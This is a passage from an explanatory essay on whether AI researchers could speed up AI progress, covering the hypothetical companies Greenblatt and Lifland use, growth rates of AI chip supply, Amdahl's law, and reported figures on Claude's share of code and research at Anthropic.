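Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if slowing researchers down reduces progress that much, speeding them up should increase it by about as much. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp, a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, to make at least ten times as much progress as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why human researchers happen to work at the speed beyond which more speed stops helping.

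One possible explanation is that companies have adapted to the staff they can hire. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop if it lost 99% of its water but would gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that AI research is so closely adapted to its current resources, because its supply of computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and more still helps. A reader objected that the leading models grew as well, so the number of experiments near their size did not increase. The reader also doubted that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019.

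So the comparison has the same uncertainty as Whitfill and Wu's data. It is a good reply to anyone who assumes that faster thinking would achieve little, but the figure of 20 is a guess about three hypothetical companies.

Estimates of the value of speed alone also differ widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that researchers who worked about five times faster would double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's statements imply that doubling the pace would take a speedup of about 40 times.

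### The supply of hardware

It is easy to add hardware to a mind that runs on a few chips, since its owner can rent a thousand more. But a company that already used a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its number of chips only tenfold before it had to wait for factories to make more.

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together these rates multiply the supply of computing by 3.75 a year. A thousandfold increase therefore takes more than five years, which is long compared with the timescales of an intelligence explosion.

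Most of this growth comes from higher spending rather than cheaper chips, and another five years of it would multiply the investment by almost 100. Chan and colleagues note that, relative to the American economy, AI companies are already spending more than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

Existing chips could already support millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models, and it leaves no chips for customers or experiments.

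Gains that fed on themselves within months would therefore have to come mostly from better software on existing chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives the software loop the shortest delays, because it only requires training new models, and chip production the longest delays, because it requires building new factories.

### AI research at the AI companies

AI already does some of this software work. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

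Research has sped up less than this share might suggest. In August Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Amdahl's law can explain the difference. If coding had taken up no more than half the work, then cutting its time to zero, with nothing else changed, would at most double the speed of research. Some of the code may also be of little use, since engineers probably ask for more of it when it takes less effort. So the share of code is good evidence that AI can supply a lot of labour, but weak evidence of how fast research is moving.

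A broader measure covers research as well as engineering. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, with people supervising only at a high level. According to Chan and colleagues, the share had been 1% in March. A rise this fast suggests that AI can take over whole tasks and not just help with them. But the estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a company is likely to hand over its easiest tasks first. The direct effect on speed is also modest, since the whole would run only 1.35 times faster even if Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest went on as before.

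People still do much of the work of choosing which ideas to pursue. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives Ord's view that coding may not be the bottleneck, because AI research also means deciding which experiments to run and spotting the important conceptual problems. Anthropic tested part of this by asking Claude to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

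Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI is better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Choosing a whole line of research may be harder to learn than choosing the next step. The results of a single step often arrive quickly, but the value of a line of research may not be clear for months or years, so models have fewer examples to learn from.

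An AI with poor judgment can still make progress by trying many proposals and keeping those that work. If one proposal in ten is good, choosing at random takes ten experiments per success on average, while a researcher whose choices are good half the time needs two. Choosing at random therefore takes five times as many chips for the same result, and adding more or faster copies of the AI does not supply those chips.
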